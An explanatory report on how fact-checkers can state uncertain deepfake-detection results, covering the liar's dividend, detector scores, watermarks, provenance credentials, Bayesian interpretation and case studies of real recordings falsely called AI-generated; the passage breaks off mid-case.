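# Reporting uncertain deepfake findings without helping people deny real evidence

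## The liar's dividend and the kinds of authenticity evidence

Media authentication is the work of finding out whether a photograph, video or sound recording is what it appears to be. Fact-checkers, newsrooms, forensic examiners and human rights investigators all do it. AI has made the work harder because almost anyone can now produce a deepfake, a recording made or altered with AI so that people seem to say or do things they never did. Checkers usually reach a degree of confidence rather than certainty, but the public gets a verdict, a short statement of the finding such as "likely AI-generated" or "inconclusive".

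When a checker reports doubt about a genuine recording, the person the recording incriminates can quote that doubt. But if the checker leaves the doubt out, some verdicts will publicly turn out to be wrong, and wrongly calling a real recording fake helps a liar more than any amount of hedging.

On February 28, 2026, U.S. strikes hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of newly dug children's graves. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) recount in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated, and that later verification confirmed it was authentic. If a fact-checker had published a finding of "possibly AI" before then, the people calling the photograph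 fake could have cited that finding as evidence.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) argues that a prediction nobody can trust is worse than no prediction. One of its examples is Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, which gave wrong or contradictory answers when users asked about AI-generated missile videos in June 2025. The argument is strong for a chatbot that answers many people within seconds, but weaker for a newsroom, because an accusation of fakery keeps circulating while the newsroom says nothing.

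### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake, when the existence of convincing fakes makes that claim plausible. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term. They posted their draft in July 2018 and published the final version as Chesney and Citron (2019), *Deep Fakes*. Most of the harms *Deep Fakes* surveys come from people believing in something that never happened, as when a forged video of a candidate appears on the eve of an election. The liar's dividend instead comes from people doubting a real recording because the person in it calls it a deepfake.

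A false denial works only if the audience already knows how good fakes can be. Chesney and Citron therefore concluded that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. Awareness campaigns that protect people from forgeries thus also make them readier to doubt the truth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a denial is credible in proportion to how common people believe fabrication to be. Liars therefore benefit from that belief however many deepfakes there actually are.

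In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe experiments in which American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician involved dismiss them as misinformation. The researchers distinguish two ways such a denial can help the politician.

One route is informational uncertainty, where the politician makes everything seem doubtful, as in the line the researchers showed participants, "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." A voter who wants to get it right then has nothing firm to judge by and may give the politician the benefit of the doubt. The other route is oppositional rallying, where the politician blames enemies for the supposed forgery, which gives supporters a reason to unite. The researchers' example is Jim Fouts, an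 American mayor who called recordings of his derogatory remarks phony and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

The researchers expected uncertainty to work best on people in the political middle and rallying on the politician's own side. Rallying may work without changing anyone's mind about the recording. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises a similar possibility, that the harm comes less from voters believing fakes than from their having an excuse to disbelieve what is genuine.

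A vague "inconclusive" from an expert helps a politician who claims that nobody can know whether a recording is real, because a neutral party now seems to agree. Rallying supporters depends much less on what the checker finds, since a politician can keep doing it after a firm finding that the recording is genuine by treating the checker as another enemy. Better wording in verdicts can probably do more against claims of uncertainty than against rallying.

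### Four questions inside "is it fake?"

People who ask whether a recording is fake may be asking whether AI played any part in making the file, whether someone materially changed the content (altered what it shows), whether the caption is true, or whether anyone meant to deceive. The answers often differ, and a false denial can work by presenting the answer to one question as the answer to another.

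AI plays a part in many genuine pictures. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that photo applications may apply AI touch-ups automatically, without the user realising it. They expect more and more media to mix authentic and synthetic material. When a phone filter uses AI to smooth skin or brighten a night scene, AI has altered the picture, but the event it shows still happened.

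It is harder to settle whether a change is material. Young and colleagues contrast minor touch-ups with removing a person or swapping a face, but concede that the line is difficult to draw in practice. A program that sharpens a blurred number plate may be clarifying the digits or inventing them. Verdicts often don't address this. When the fact-checking outlet Lead Stories looked into a supposed clip of Prince Harry striking his wife, for *FAKE Video Of Prince Harry Hitting Meghan In The Face* (2026), an online tool returned the finding "made or edited with OpenAI". That finding could describe either an invented scene or a genuine clip that somebody had retouched, in which case the incident would be real.

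An authentic photograph can carry a false caption or date. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the date stored with a real photograph to make a current event look old or a past catastrophe look current. A search for traces of AI would correctly find none. A fake video can also contain a real statement. *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (Lead Stories, 2026) reported that a video of the U.S. vice president was AI-made, but that Vance really had asked for "another chance" at a summit. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have concluded, wrongly, that he never said it.

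Analyzing a video cannot show why someone shared it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a clip of the philanthropist dancing first appeared on Instagram with notices that it was AI, and that an account on X shared it twelve days later with the words "OMG, this isn't AI". The footage was the same in both posts, so analyzing it could not show whether the second account meant to deceive or had itself been fooled.

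Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions: detectors, watermarks, provenance credentials and contextual verification. Each covers only some of the ground.

### Detectors

A detector is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, introduced in 2026, is a typical design. According to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight (2026), the tool looks for statistical traces common in AI-generated video and returns a number for each frame and an overall probability for the clip.

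A detector returns a number called a score. For the Susan Dell video, the service Hive Moderation gave 87.5% and another, Sightengine, gave readings as high as 99%. To turn a score into a yes or no, the tool or its user sets a threshold and calls any file that scores above it AI-generated. A newsroom with a threshold of 80% would have had a "yes" from both services, but at 90% it would have had a "yes" from Sightengine's highest reading and none from Hive.

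A detector can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false alarm flags a genuine file as AI-generated, and a miss passes an AI-generated or altered file as genuine. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. A miss helps a forger by making the fake more credible, while a false alarm gives someone who is lying about a real recording what looks like an independent finding that it is fake.

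A positive result means that the file resembles the AI-made material the detector can recognise. The result alone does not give the chance that the file is fake, which also depends on how common fakes are among files of that kind. A negative result means that the detector found too little resemblance. The file may be genuine, it may come from a generator whose output the detector cannot recognise, or someone may have processed it to hide signs of AI generation. Young and colleagues add that the fakes that the best detectors miss could do the most damage, because people trust those detectors most.

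A detection result also applies only to the file tested, and a denier can exploit that. Young and colleagues describe how a denier can use an image generator to make a near copy of a real photograph and run the copy through a detector. The detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, and the denier presents that result as if it were about the original.

People who check images for faults by eye raise false alarms, as detection software does. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests looking for garbled text within an image. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, of being an AI creation because the lettering on his blanket made no sense. Ismail spent hours insisting that he was real. Alimardani and Rigot explain that misspelled English is common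 on mass-produced textiles.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator puts into its output and that a matching checker can read. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID. OpenAI adopted it for images in May 2026, and Meta uses its own system, Content Seal.

A watermark match is far more specific evidence that AI played a part than a detector's score, but it doesn't show how large that part was. Google tells users that a SynthID match means its AI made or edited all or part of the image or video. Young and colleagues show how an attacker could use this to discredit an authentic photograph. The attacker changes an insignificant detail with a generative "fill" or "erase" tool, which accurately marks the result as AI-modified. A simple checker then reads the watermark and labels the whole photograph as AI.

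Companies disagree about what a missing watermark means. Google's help page states that if the checker finds no SynthID signal, Google AI did not create or edit the image. That claim is too strong, because the same page says the signal can become undetectable after many alterations. EBU Spotlight also saw the checker fail on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, more carefully treats a "not detected" result as an absence of evidence that rules out neither OpenAI's models nor anyone else's. OpenAI's reading is the better one. Each company's checker looks for that company's own marks, and fakes from open-source generators may carry none, so a report can defensibly say "no Google watermark found" but not "not AI".

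### Provenance credentials

Provenance credentials are signed data, attached to a file, that record its origin and edits. The main standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes the record and signs it digitally, and the signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the record afterwards. Both genuine and synthetic photographs can carry credentials, so this is the only one of the three technical signals that can provide positive evidence that a recording is real.

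Valid credentials show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but they do not prove that the content is true. Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. They sketch an attack in which someone takes a screenshot of an AI-made image, signs it with a stolen certificate and adds the claim that a camera captured it. The details in a valid record can still show whether an edit was material. If the checker displays a thumbnail of the original picture and marks the region that changed, anyone can see that a photograph an attacker has labeled "AI-edited" differs from the original only in a trivial spot, and the label no longer discredits it.

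Credentials can also be present but invalid. Google lists innocent causes for this, including an editing program that failed to update the record, an unsupported format and a software bug.

Missing credentials mean very little at present, since most files never had any. Screenshots, resizing, format changes and ordinary uploads can also remove them, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. A checker's wording can mislead too. OpenAI's tool returns "detected" only for a valid record that names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation step, so it returns "not detected" for an image whose credentials name another company's AI model.

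The meaning of a missing record may change as the standard spreads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that once most authentic recordings carry signatures, the lack of one becomes a signal. Signed recordings then become very hard to deny, but genuine unsigned ones become easier to deny than they are now. Politicians' press offices can adapt, but Young and colleagues worry about citizens who film human rights abuses without access to signing tools.

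### Contextual verification

Contextual verification means checking a recording against its source, place, time, witnesses and other footage. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) explains that a detector score is only one input in newsrooms. Checkers also trace the first post and the accounts that spread it, read any surviving metadata, check whether the sound, lip movements and lighting are consistent, and compare the recording with independent material.

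Independent confirmation is the only kind of evidence that bears directly on the caption. If a second camera caught the same event from another angle, a detector's false alarm on the first recording matters much less. It can also establish that an event happened when the recording of it turns out to be synthetic, as with Vance's remark at the summit.

Missing corroboration is harder to interpret. A clip that circulated in November 2026 appeared to show damage to a skyscraper in Riyadh after a Houthi attack on the city. Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) rejected it partly because the established outlets covering the attack had not carried it, and partly because two tools reported editing or AI generation. The lack of coverage is good evidence here, since real damage to a tower in a capital city would have been widely covered. Lead Stories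 used the same argument about Prince Harry, where it carries less weight because outlets can easily miss what happens inside a family. Alimardani and Rigot describe Israeli evacuation notices reaching Tehran in June 2025 while residents were under an internet and communications blackout. The argument carries almost no weight in such a place, because a lone video from a city under blackout would lack corroboration whether or not it was genuine.

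## What a detector's score does and does not establish

A detector's flag, like missing corroboration, is evidence that a file is fake only to the extent that it is more common among fakes than among genuine files.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a detector's result if the file is fake, divided by the probability of the same result if the file is genuine. A ratio above 1 favours fake, a ratio below 1 favours genuine, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

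The checker also needs a starting point, the base rate. This is the share of fakes among files of the same kind, before any check. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds of a fake after the result = odds of a fake before the result × likelihood ratio

If a detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine files, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5, or 18. If one file in ten is fake, a flag raises the odds that a file is fake from 1:9 to 18:9, which is a 67% chance. A clean result comes from 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine files, so its ratio is 10 ÷ 95, or about 0.105.

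| Base rate | Chance of a fake after a flag | Chance of a fake after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

The top row is so low because genuine files far outnumber fakes. Of 1,000 files with a 1% base rate, 10 are fake, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 genuine files, so only 9 of about 59 flags are correct.

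A better detector has the same problem when fakes are rarer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* considers 100,000 hypothetical interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless cases. When 1% of interactions are attacks, about 48% of the interventions are correct. That share falls to about 8% when 0.1% are attacks, and to under 1% when 0.01% are.

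Rates like these suit a platform that scans every upload, but fact-checkers mostly see files that somebody already disputes, and fakes are much more common among those. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that analyses contested media for journalists and human rights defenders. According to WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026), about a third of the cases it receives are authentic media that somebody has wrongly called AI-generated, so at most two thirds are fakes. If two thirds are fakes, a flag from the example detector is right 97% of the time, but a clean result still leaves a 17% chance that the file is fake.

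Real detectors vary far more than the example suggests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated with claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detector PGC flagged 15.5% of the AI images and 14.6% of the photographs. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so a PGC flag is almost no evidence that such an image is fake. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 60% of the AI images and 1.6% of the photographs, a ratio of about 38. That 1.6% is only ten photographs, though. With five false alarms the ratio would have been 77, and with twenty it would have been 19. Gemini may also have been trained on some of these widely shared images. Because it missed 40% of the AI images, its clean results are weak evidence that an image is real. If half the images being checked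 are fake, one that Gemini doesn't flag still has a 29% chance of being fake.

Accuracy figures can hide all this. *VendorBench-100* (2026) tested 36 models on 100 images, 79 of them fake. On that set, a tool that called every image fake would be 79% accurate, but its flags would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Why "97% AI" is rarely a 97% probability

A detector's percentage means different things in different products. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that a score of 50% from its text detector means half of the document contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing. GPTZero's help page *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* defines 90% as being right 90% of the time "on similar documents". GPTZero's score is therefore a probability, but it holds only if the document being checked resembles the ones GPTZero measured. Sightengine's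 *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* describes its image and video moderation scores as the model's confidence and leaves users to choose thresholds.

According to Hive's *Image and Video Detection*, the software scores each face in a picture separately and returns the highest score. A genuine picture is therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged if it shows many faces. If 1% of genuine faces scored above the threshold, and the errors were independent, about 26% of genuine pictures with thirty faces would be flagged. Hive also recommends different thresholds for images and videos: 0.9 for a deepfake image, but 0.5 on two consecutive frames for a deepfake video. A score of 0.6 would therefore not flag a still but could flag a clip.

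*VendorBench-100* found that Neural Defend, a commercial service, returns a label together with its confidence in that label, so "97%" quoted without the label could mean 97% confidence that the image is genuine.

Some detectors do estimate the probability that a file is fake, but that estimate depends on the base rate of fakes in the training data. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) show in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* that the log-odds a detector learns to output are the sum of the log-likelihood ratio and the log-odds of a fake in the training data. Developers usually train on equal numbers of fake and genuine files, which makes the second term zero. A score of 97% from such a detector is therefore at best correct when half of all files are fake.

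A reader who knows that a detector's score is based on a 50% base rate of fakes can adjust it for a different base rate. A score of 97% is odds of 97 to 3, a likelihood ratio of about 32. If the base rate is 10%, the chance of a fake is 78%, and if it is 1%, the chance is 25%.

### Calibration

The conversion works only if the detector's scores were calibrated for its own training mix, meaning that they matched how often files were actually fake. Of the files that a well-calibrated detector scores at 90%, nine in ten are fake. Researchers usually report a calibration error, calculated by grouping files by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its actual share of fakes. An error of 0.05 means the scores are off by five percentage points on average.

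Developers can make this error very small on material like the detector's training data. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports an error of 0.006 for an image detector on test images like those used to fit it, and 0.011 after re-encoding them. The real and synthetic training images differed in format, which a detector can exploit, so even these results may make the tool look better than it is.

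Scores become much less reliable when the fakes come from a new source. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested three face-swap detectors on 20 or 21 face generators each, 61 pairs in all. The calibration error of the raw scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.58 and was strongly correlated with how badly the detector separated that generator's fakes from genuine faces.

Biswas then tried the usual correction on one of the three detectors. He fitted it to the detector's scores on six generators that the detector handled well, then applied it unchanged to all the generators. The mean error was 0.033 where the detector separated fakes well and 0.451 where it did little better than guessing. A generator's release date made no significant difference once Biswas accounted for how well the detector performed. The detector did worse on one 2019 lip-sync program than on most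 newer tools.

About 100 labelled frames from the new generator were enough to bring the error back down to between 0.03 and 0.05. That helps a platform that sees thousands of files from one source, but a newsroom with a single disputed clip from an unknown generator has no labelled frames to use. Even a corrected score may contain no information. If a detector cannot distinguish a generator's fakes from real faces, a well-calibrated version of it returns roughly the base rate for every file.

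Some detectors also estimate their own uncertainty, but the estimate can mislead users by being lower when the detector performs worse. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, trained such detectors on four face-manipulation methods and tested them on a fifth. When FaceSwap was left out of training, one detector recognised only 18% of FaceSwap fakes, with an average uncertainty of 0.193. When another method was left out, it was right 71% of the time, with a higher uncertainty of 0.252.

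Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to detectors learning surface traces of the fakes they train on. When a new generator lacks those traces, the score shifts toward "real". New generators therefore mostly cause detectors to miss fakes, but some detectors also raise many false alarms. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the detector FakeVLM flagged almost half of the genuine photographs.

Compression and copying also make detectors less reliable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reviews tests on re-digitised fakes, such as photographs of a screen. Several established detection methods correctly identified between 0.1% and 46.3% of them. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined three open detectors into a system that ranked fakes above genuine faces almost perfectly on 2,000 images. On 80 screenshots, they could not distinguish its performance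 from guessing. They then found that the genuine and synthetic faces in the larger set had different compression settings, so a program could have sorted them by those settings alone. The detectors may have been relying on this difference, which taking a screenshot removes.

Light edits are hard to detect for a different reason. *VendorBench-100* explains that when a photograph is authentic except for a small synthetic patch, the authentic part pulls the whole image's score toward "real". Yu and colleagues had 20 edited images whose originals they could trace. For 17 of them, most of the 24 detectors and models accepted both versions as authentic. In one, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 correctly told the two versions apart. A clean result on such a file has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so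 it cannot support a claim that the picture is unaltered.

### Several tools at once

Checkers often run a file through several detectors and report that the results agree. This agreement is weaker evidence if the detectors tend to make mistakes on the same files.

Suppose two detectors each have the error rates of the example, and their errors are independent. Their likelihood ratios multiply, 18 × 18 = 324, so two flags raise the probability that a file is fake from a 1% base rate to 77%. If the second detector is a copy of the first under another name, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 15%. If the second detector instead flags half of the genuine files that the first one wrongly flags, its flag contributes a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8, and the probability is 25%.

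Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested four classifiers and OpenAI's SynthID watermark checker on 200 images from an OpenAI generator and 200 genuine photographs. When one flag out of five was enough to call an image fake, the false-alarm rate was 28%. Requiring two flags cut that rate to 2% and raised the likelihood ratio from 3.5 to about 46, while the share of fakes caught fell only from 98% to 91.5%. Requiring three flags produced no false alarms among the 200 photographs but caught only 69% of the fakes. Ali notes that a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.8% would be consistent with the three-flag result.

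In Ali's larger test, which used 2,000 genuine photographs, one classifier wrongly flagged 336 and another wrongly flagged 110. If those errors had been independent, about 18 photographs would have received both flags, but at least 32 did. Agreement between the two classifiers was still useful evidence, but multiplying their ratios would have overstated its strength. The photographs were uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, so tools might share more false alarms on recent phone pictures, which often undergo AI processing.

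For text, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran the same comparison on 1.77 million web pages known to be human-written. Two detectors jointly flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected under independence, so their false alarms were independent. Their misses were correlated, at 0.27 on one set of AI text and 0.18 on another. A third detector, from the same developer as one of these two, failed the independence test on AI text, so the study left it out of its estimates.

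Different detectors can miss the same AI images. On 37% of the AI images that Yu and colleagues collected, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors and models returned "real". Five clean results may therefore be little better evidence than one that an image is real. A report that several tools "found no sign of AI" sounds like repeated confirmation, but the tools may all have missed the same signs.

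A combined score can be worse than its individual scores. Singh and colleagues' system merged five scores, but three came from versions of the same detector and depended on the same preparation step. On a collection of faces, the merged score did no better than the best of the five until the researchers refitted it to that collection. Checkers gain more from evidence that can go wrong for different reasons, such as footage from a second camera.

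### Inconclusive results

An inconclusive result is one that favours neither fake nor genuine, meaning its likelihood ratio is near 1. For example, if a tool gives an inconclusive result on 40% of blurred, much-forwarded fakes and 40% of genuine clips of the same quality, the ratio is 40 ÷ 40 = 1. An inconclusive result on such a clip does not change the odds that it is fake.

WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its response force analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons such as poor media quality or training data that did not represent the material. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* describes one such case, a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians. The force could not establish whether the recording was real or fake.

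"Inconclusive" sounds like a 50% chance that the recording is fake. Suppose a reader thought the chance was 5%, based on the recording's source and the witnesses. If the word moves them to 50%, they have treated the result as having a likelihood ratio of 19, which is more than a flag from the example detector would justify. The misreading therefore gives more help to someone who falsely calls a real recording fake than a false alarm would, even though the checker has made no error.

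The likelihood ratio for an inconclusive result isn't always 1. Forgers sometimes degrade a file deliberately to hide traces of generation. If half of fakes and 30% of genuine clips came out inconclusive, the ratio would be about 1.7, and a 10% chance that a clip is fake would rise to 16%. Where witnesses film under pressure on cheap phones and pass clips through messaging apps, genuine footage may be more likely than fakes to come out inconclusive. A checker therefore needs to know why the result was inconclusive. "The file is too compressed for this tool" describes the file's quality. If one tool flags the file and another passes it, the results partly cancel. For two independent detectors like the one in the example, the combined ratio is 18 × 0.105, or about 1.9, which is mild support for a fake.

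Software can also turn a failure into a confident answer without telling the user. In an early version of Singh and colleagues' system, any detector that could not open an image returned 0.0, which the program treated as "certainly real". They changed the code to record a missing value instead. When they then tested it on a one-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth was 0.019, a confident "real". The system returned a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated, with a warning that some detectors had failed. A rule that withholds any verdict unless two differently built detectors return scores would have prevented this result.

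### A denial as evidence

The same calculation applies to a denial from someone who appears in a damaging recording. The denial's likelihood ratio is the probability that the person would deny the recording if it were fake, divided by the probability that they would deny it if it were genuine.

If 95% of framed people and 90% of guilty people deny a recording, a denial is 1.06 times as likely from a framed person as from a guilty one. It would raise the chance that the recording is fake from 50% to 51%. How sincere the denial sounds hardly matters unless innocent people are noticeably more convincing. Politicians have denied authentic recordings just as a framed politician would. WITNESS describes a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana who claimed that an authentic recording of his campaign speech was doctored, and Digital Watch reports a politician who dismissed genuine recordings as AI-made.

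This argument depends on the assumption that the guilty lose nothing by lying. Suppose a false denial brings a benefit *B* if people believe it and a loss *C* if somebody exposes it, which happens with probability *q*. Denying is then better than saying nothing only when (1 − *q*) × *B* is greater than *q* × *C*. If *C* is four times *B*, a guilty person does better by denying only when the risk of exposure is below 20%.

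If this risk persuades most guilty people to keep quiet, so that only 30% of them deny, the ratio for a denial rises from 1.06 to about 3.2. A denial then raises a 50% chance of a fake to 76%. Silence lowers that 50% chance to 7%, because only 5% of framed people stay silent, against 70% of guilty ones.

So a denial can be good evidence, depending on how easily a lie could be caught. A politician who answers "I was in another city that evening, and here are the people I was with" has given journalists something to check, and risks being caught if it is false. WITNESS (2026) describes a different kind of response: "We don't know, and we can't know in this environment." Nobody can expose that as false, so *q* is zero and the statement is worthless as evidence. It is also an example of the informational uncertainty that Schiff and colleagues described. Their other route, rallying supporters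 against an enemy, reduces what a politician loses when a lie is exposed, because supporters will blame the fact-checker.

A weak detector can also make denials less informative by discouraging framed people from speaking up. Detectors miss many fakes, so if the public treats a clean result as proof that the denier lied, a framed person who denies a fake risks being called a liar. Some framed people might then keep quiet, and a denial would again be weak evidence that someone was framed. The risk of exposure makes denials informative only when exposure rests on evidence that is rarely wrong, such as a second recording of the event.

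WITNESS's figure of one third cannot be used as the ratio for denials. It is the share of disputed recordings that were genuine. It includes recordings disputed by confused audiences as well as politicians, and it leaves out guilty people who never denied anything. Many files reach a checker because somebody denied them, so a base rate taken from disputed files already includes the effect of the denial. Applying the ratio to that base rate would count the denial twice in the denier's favor.

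### Who supplies the base rate

Any published probability that a clip is fake depends on an assumed base rate, the share of fakes among clips like it. If the tool sets that rate, it is usually an unstated 50%, because the tool was trained on equal numbers of real and fake clips. The software has no information about whether a clip came from a random sample of uploads or from a leak disputed by two political parties.

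A checker can take the modest approach of reporting only that the tool flags fakes 18 times as often as genuine files, and let readers combine that with their own beliefs about how likely the recording was to be fake. But liars try to change those beliefs. Someone who has been persuaded over months that half of everything online is fake would conclude from the flag that this recording is about 95% likely to be fake, while a more trusting reader who started at 1% would conclude that it is about 15% likely.

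Evidence suggests that people's starting beliefs are shifting. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared listeners' judgements of real and synthetic voices in 2021 and 2026. Accuracy on synthetic voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The 2026 study used many more synthesis systems, so the comparison is not exact, but the drop on real voices suggests that listeners are now more suspicious of all voices. A listener's judgement that a voice is fake has also become weaker evidence, with its likelihood ratio falling from about 2.7 to about 2.0.

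The checker is in the best position to choose the base rate, knowing how the file surfaced and what other files of its kind turned out to be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends stating the assumed rate and reporting results over a plausible range, because nobody knows the rate precisely. For the example detector, a checker could write: "This tool flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine files. If between one in ten and one in two clips like this are fake, this flagged clip has a 67% to 95% chance of being fake." This is accurate but hard for readers who often misjudge probabilities. A denier can also quote whichever end of the range suits them, so the checker should argue for the narrowest range that the facts of the case allow.

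A checker needs error rates measured on similar files to calculate a likelihood ratio. Those rates may not exist for a recompressed clip from an unknown generator, in which case the checker should not print the tool's percentage as though it were a likelihood ratio. "One tool flagged this clip, but we don't know how often it wrongly flags forwarded phone video" gives a denier less to quote than "87% likely AI".

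## Genuine recordings that were dismissed as fake

In March 2026, X users quoted a figure of 96.9% as proof that a real video of Israel's prime minister was AI-generated. People have also dismissed genuine recordings without citing any technical finding, and some of those disputes could be settled without one.

### Denials with no technical finding

On September 1, 2025, an Instagram account posted a video of someone throwing things out of an upstairs window of the White House. The Associated Press report in Newsday describes a small black bag and a long white item. Officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing routine maintenance while the president was away, according to Fortune (2025). Hours later, Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy showed President Trump the clip in the Oval Office, and Trump said, "That's probably AI-generated."

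Trump said the video was fake because the windows are sealed and weigh about 600 pounds each. His staff's account is better evidence, because officials faced with a forgery could have called it fake and had no reason to invent a contractor. Trump may not have known what they had said, so the episode doesn't prove that he lied. But Crouse (2025), in *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real*, also quotes him telling reporters, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

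Tesla's lawyers raised a similar doubt in a California lawsuit without calling any recording fake. The family of a driver named Huang who died in a crash argued that Tesla's Autopilot driving software had failed. They wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements, including one from 2016 that two Tesla models "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person". NDTV's *Elon, Or Deepfake?* reports that Tesla opposed the request, saying that Musk could not recall the details and that he, "like many public figures", was the subject of many deepfakes.

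Deepfakes of Musk did exist, and Tesla refused to rule out that some clips of him were altered, Fortune (2023) reported. Yet Musk had made one of the disputed statements in a 2016 on-stage interview, and the video had been on YouTube for years. In late April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify about which statements were authentic. She wrote that the argument would let celebrities "avoid taking ownership of what they did actually say and do", as quoted by Gizmodo.

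Her order made it riskier to cast doubt on the clips, because a witness under oath has to answer about each one and can be prosecuted for lying. A denial under oath is therefore better evidence than one in a press statement.

Sometimes the recording itself contains enough to refute the denial. The Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate who called a video of his own speech a deepfake had spoken before a large crowd. The event also had several camera angles and a sign-language interpreter (anlen, 2025, *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*). *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (New York Times, 2023) describes a similar case in Gaza, where people called a news conference by the director of a bombed hospital "A.I. generated" although several sources had filmed it from different positions.

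A private encounter filmed by one camera is harder to verify. In January 2026 the Nigerian senator Adams Oshiomhole drew criticism for saying food was becoming too cheap. A grainy clip of about 30 seconds then spread, apparently showing him massaging a woman's foot in a private jet. His media office said somebody had made it with AI to damage him, and pointed to supposed irregularities around the six-second mark. The Whistler's *FACT-CHECK* noted that the office supplied no forensic analysis, metadata or outside expert to support this.

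The Whistler, a Nigerian news site, ran the clip through five detectors and reported that none found signs of AI. The fact-checking organisation Dubawa agreed that the denial was false, but its detection results were mixed. Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated*, published on February 9, reports that the detector Attestiv found no trace of AI, Tencent's detection assistant returned an inconclusive result, and Deepware's scanner could not analyse the video. The Whistler had also used Deepware's scanner and Tencent's assistant, Zhuque, so the two outlets seem to have got different results from the same software, possibly because they used different copies of the clip.

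Finding no signs of manipulation in a low-resolution clip is weak evidence that it is genuine. The best evidence came from the woman in the video, the South African influencer Leshaan Da Gama, who had posted it on TikTok. After the denial she wrote on Instagram, "Video wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator." Influencers gain from attention, and Dubawa got no reply when it wrote to her. Still, she had been in the cabin, and the senator's office had produced no evidence to contradict her.

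In its headline, Dubawa accuses the senator of lying, but its last paragraph concludes that there is insufficient evidence to prove the use of AI and that the video is "likely real". A lack of evidence for AI is not evidence of authenticity, and "likely real" supports "probably lied" at most. The senator's supporters could have quoted Dubawa's conclusion to dispute its headline.

### Detector results as ammunition

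In October 2023, days after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Israeli government's Twitter account posted a photograph that it said showed the burned body of a baby killed in the attack. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared it. Later that day Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million followers, posted a screenshot in which a free detector called AI or Not had classified the photograph as AI-made. One post with the screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times.

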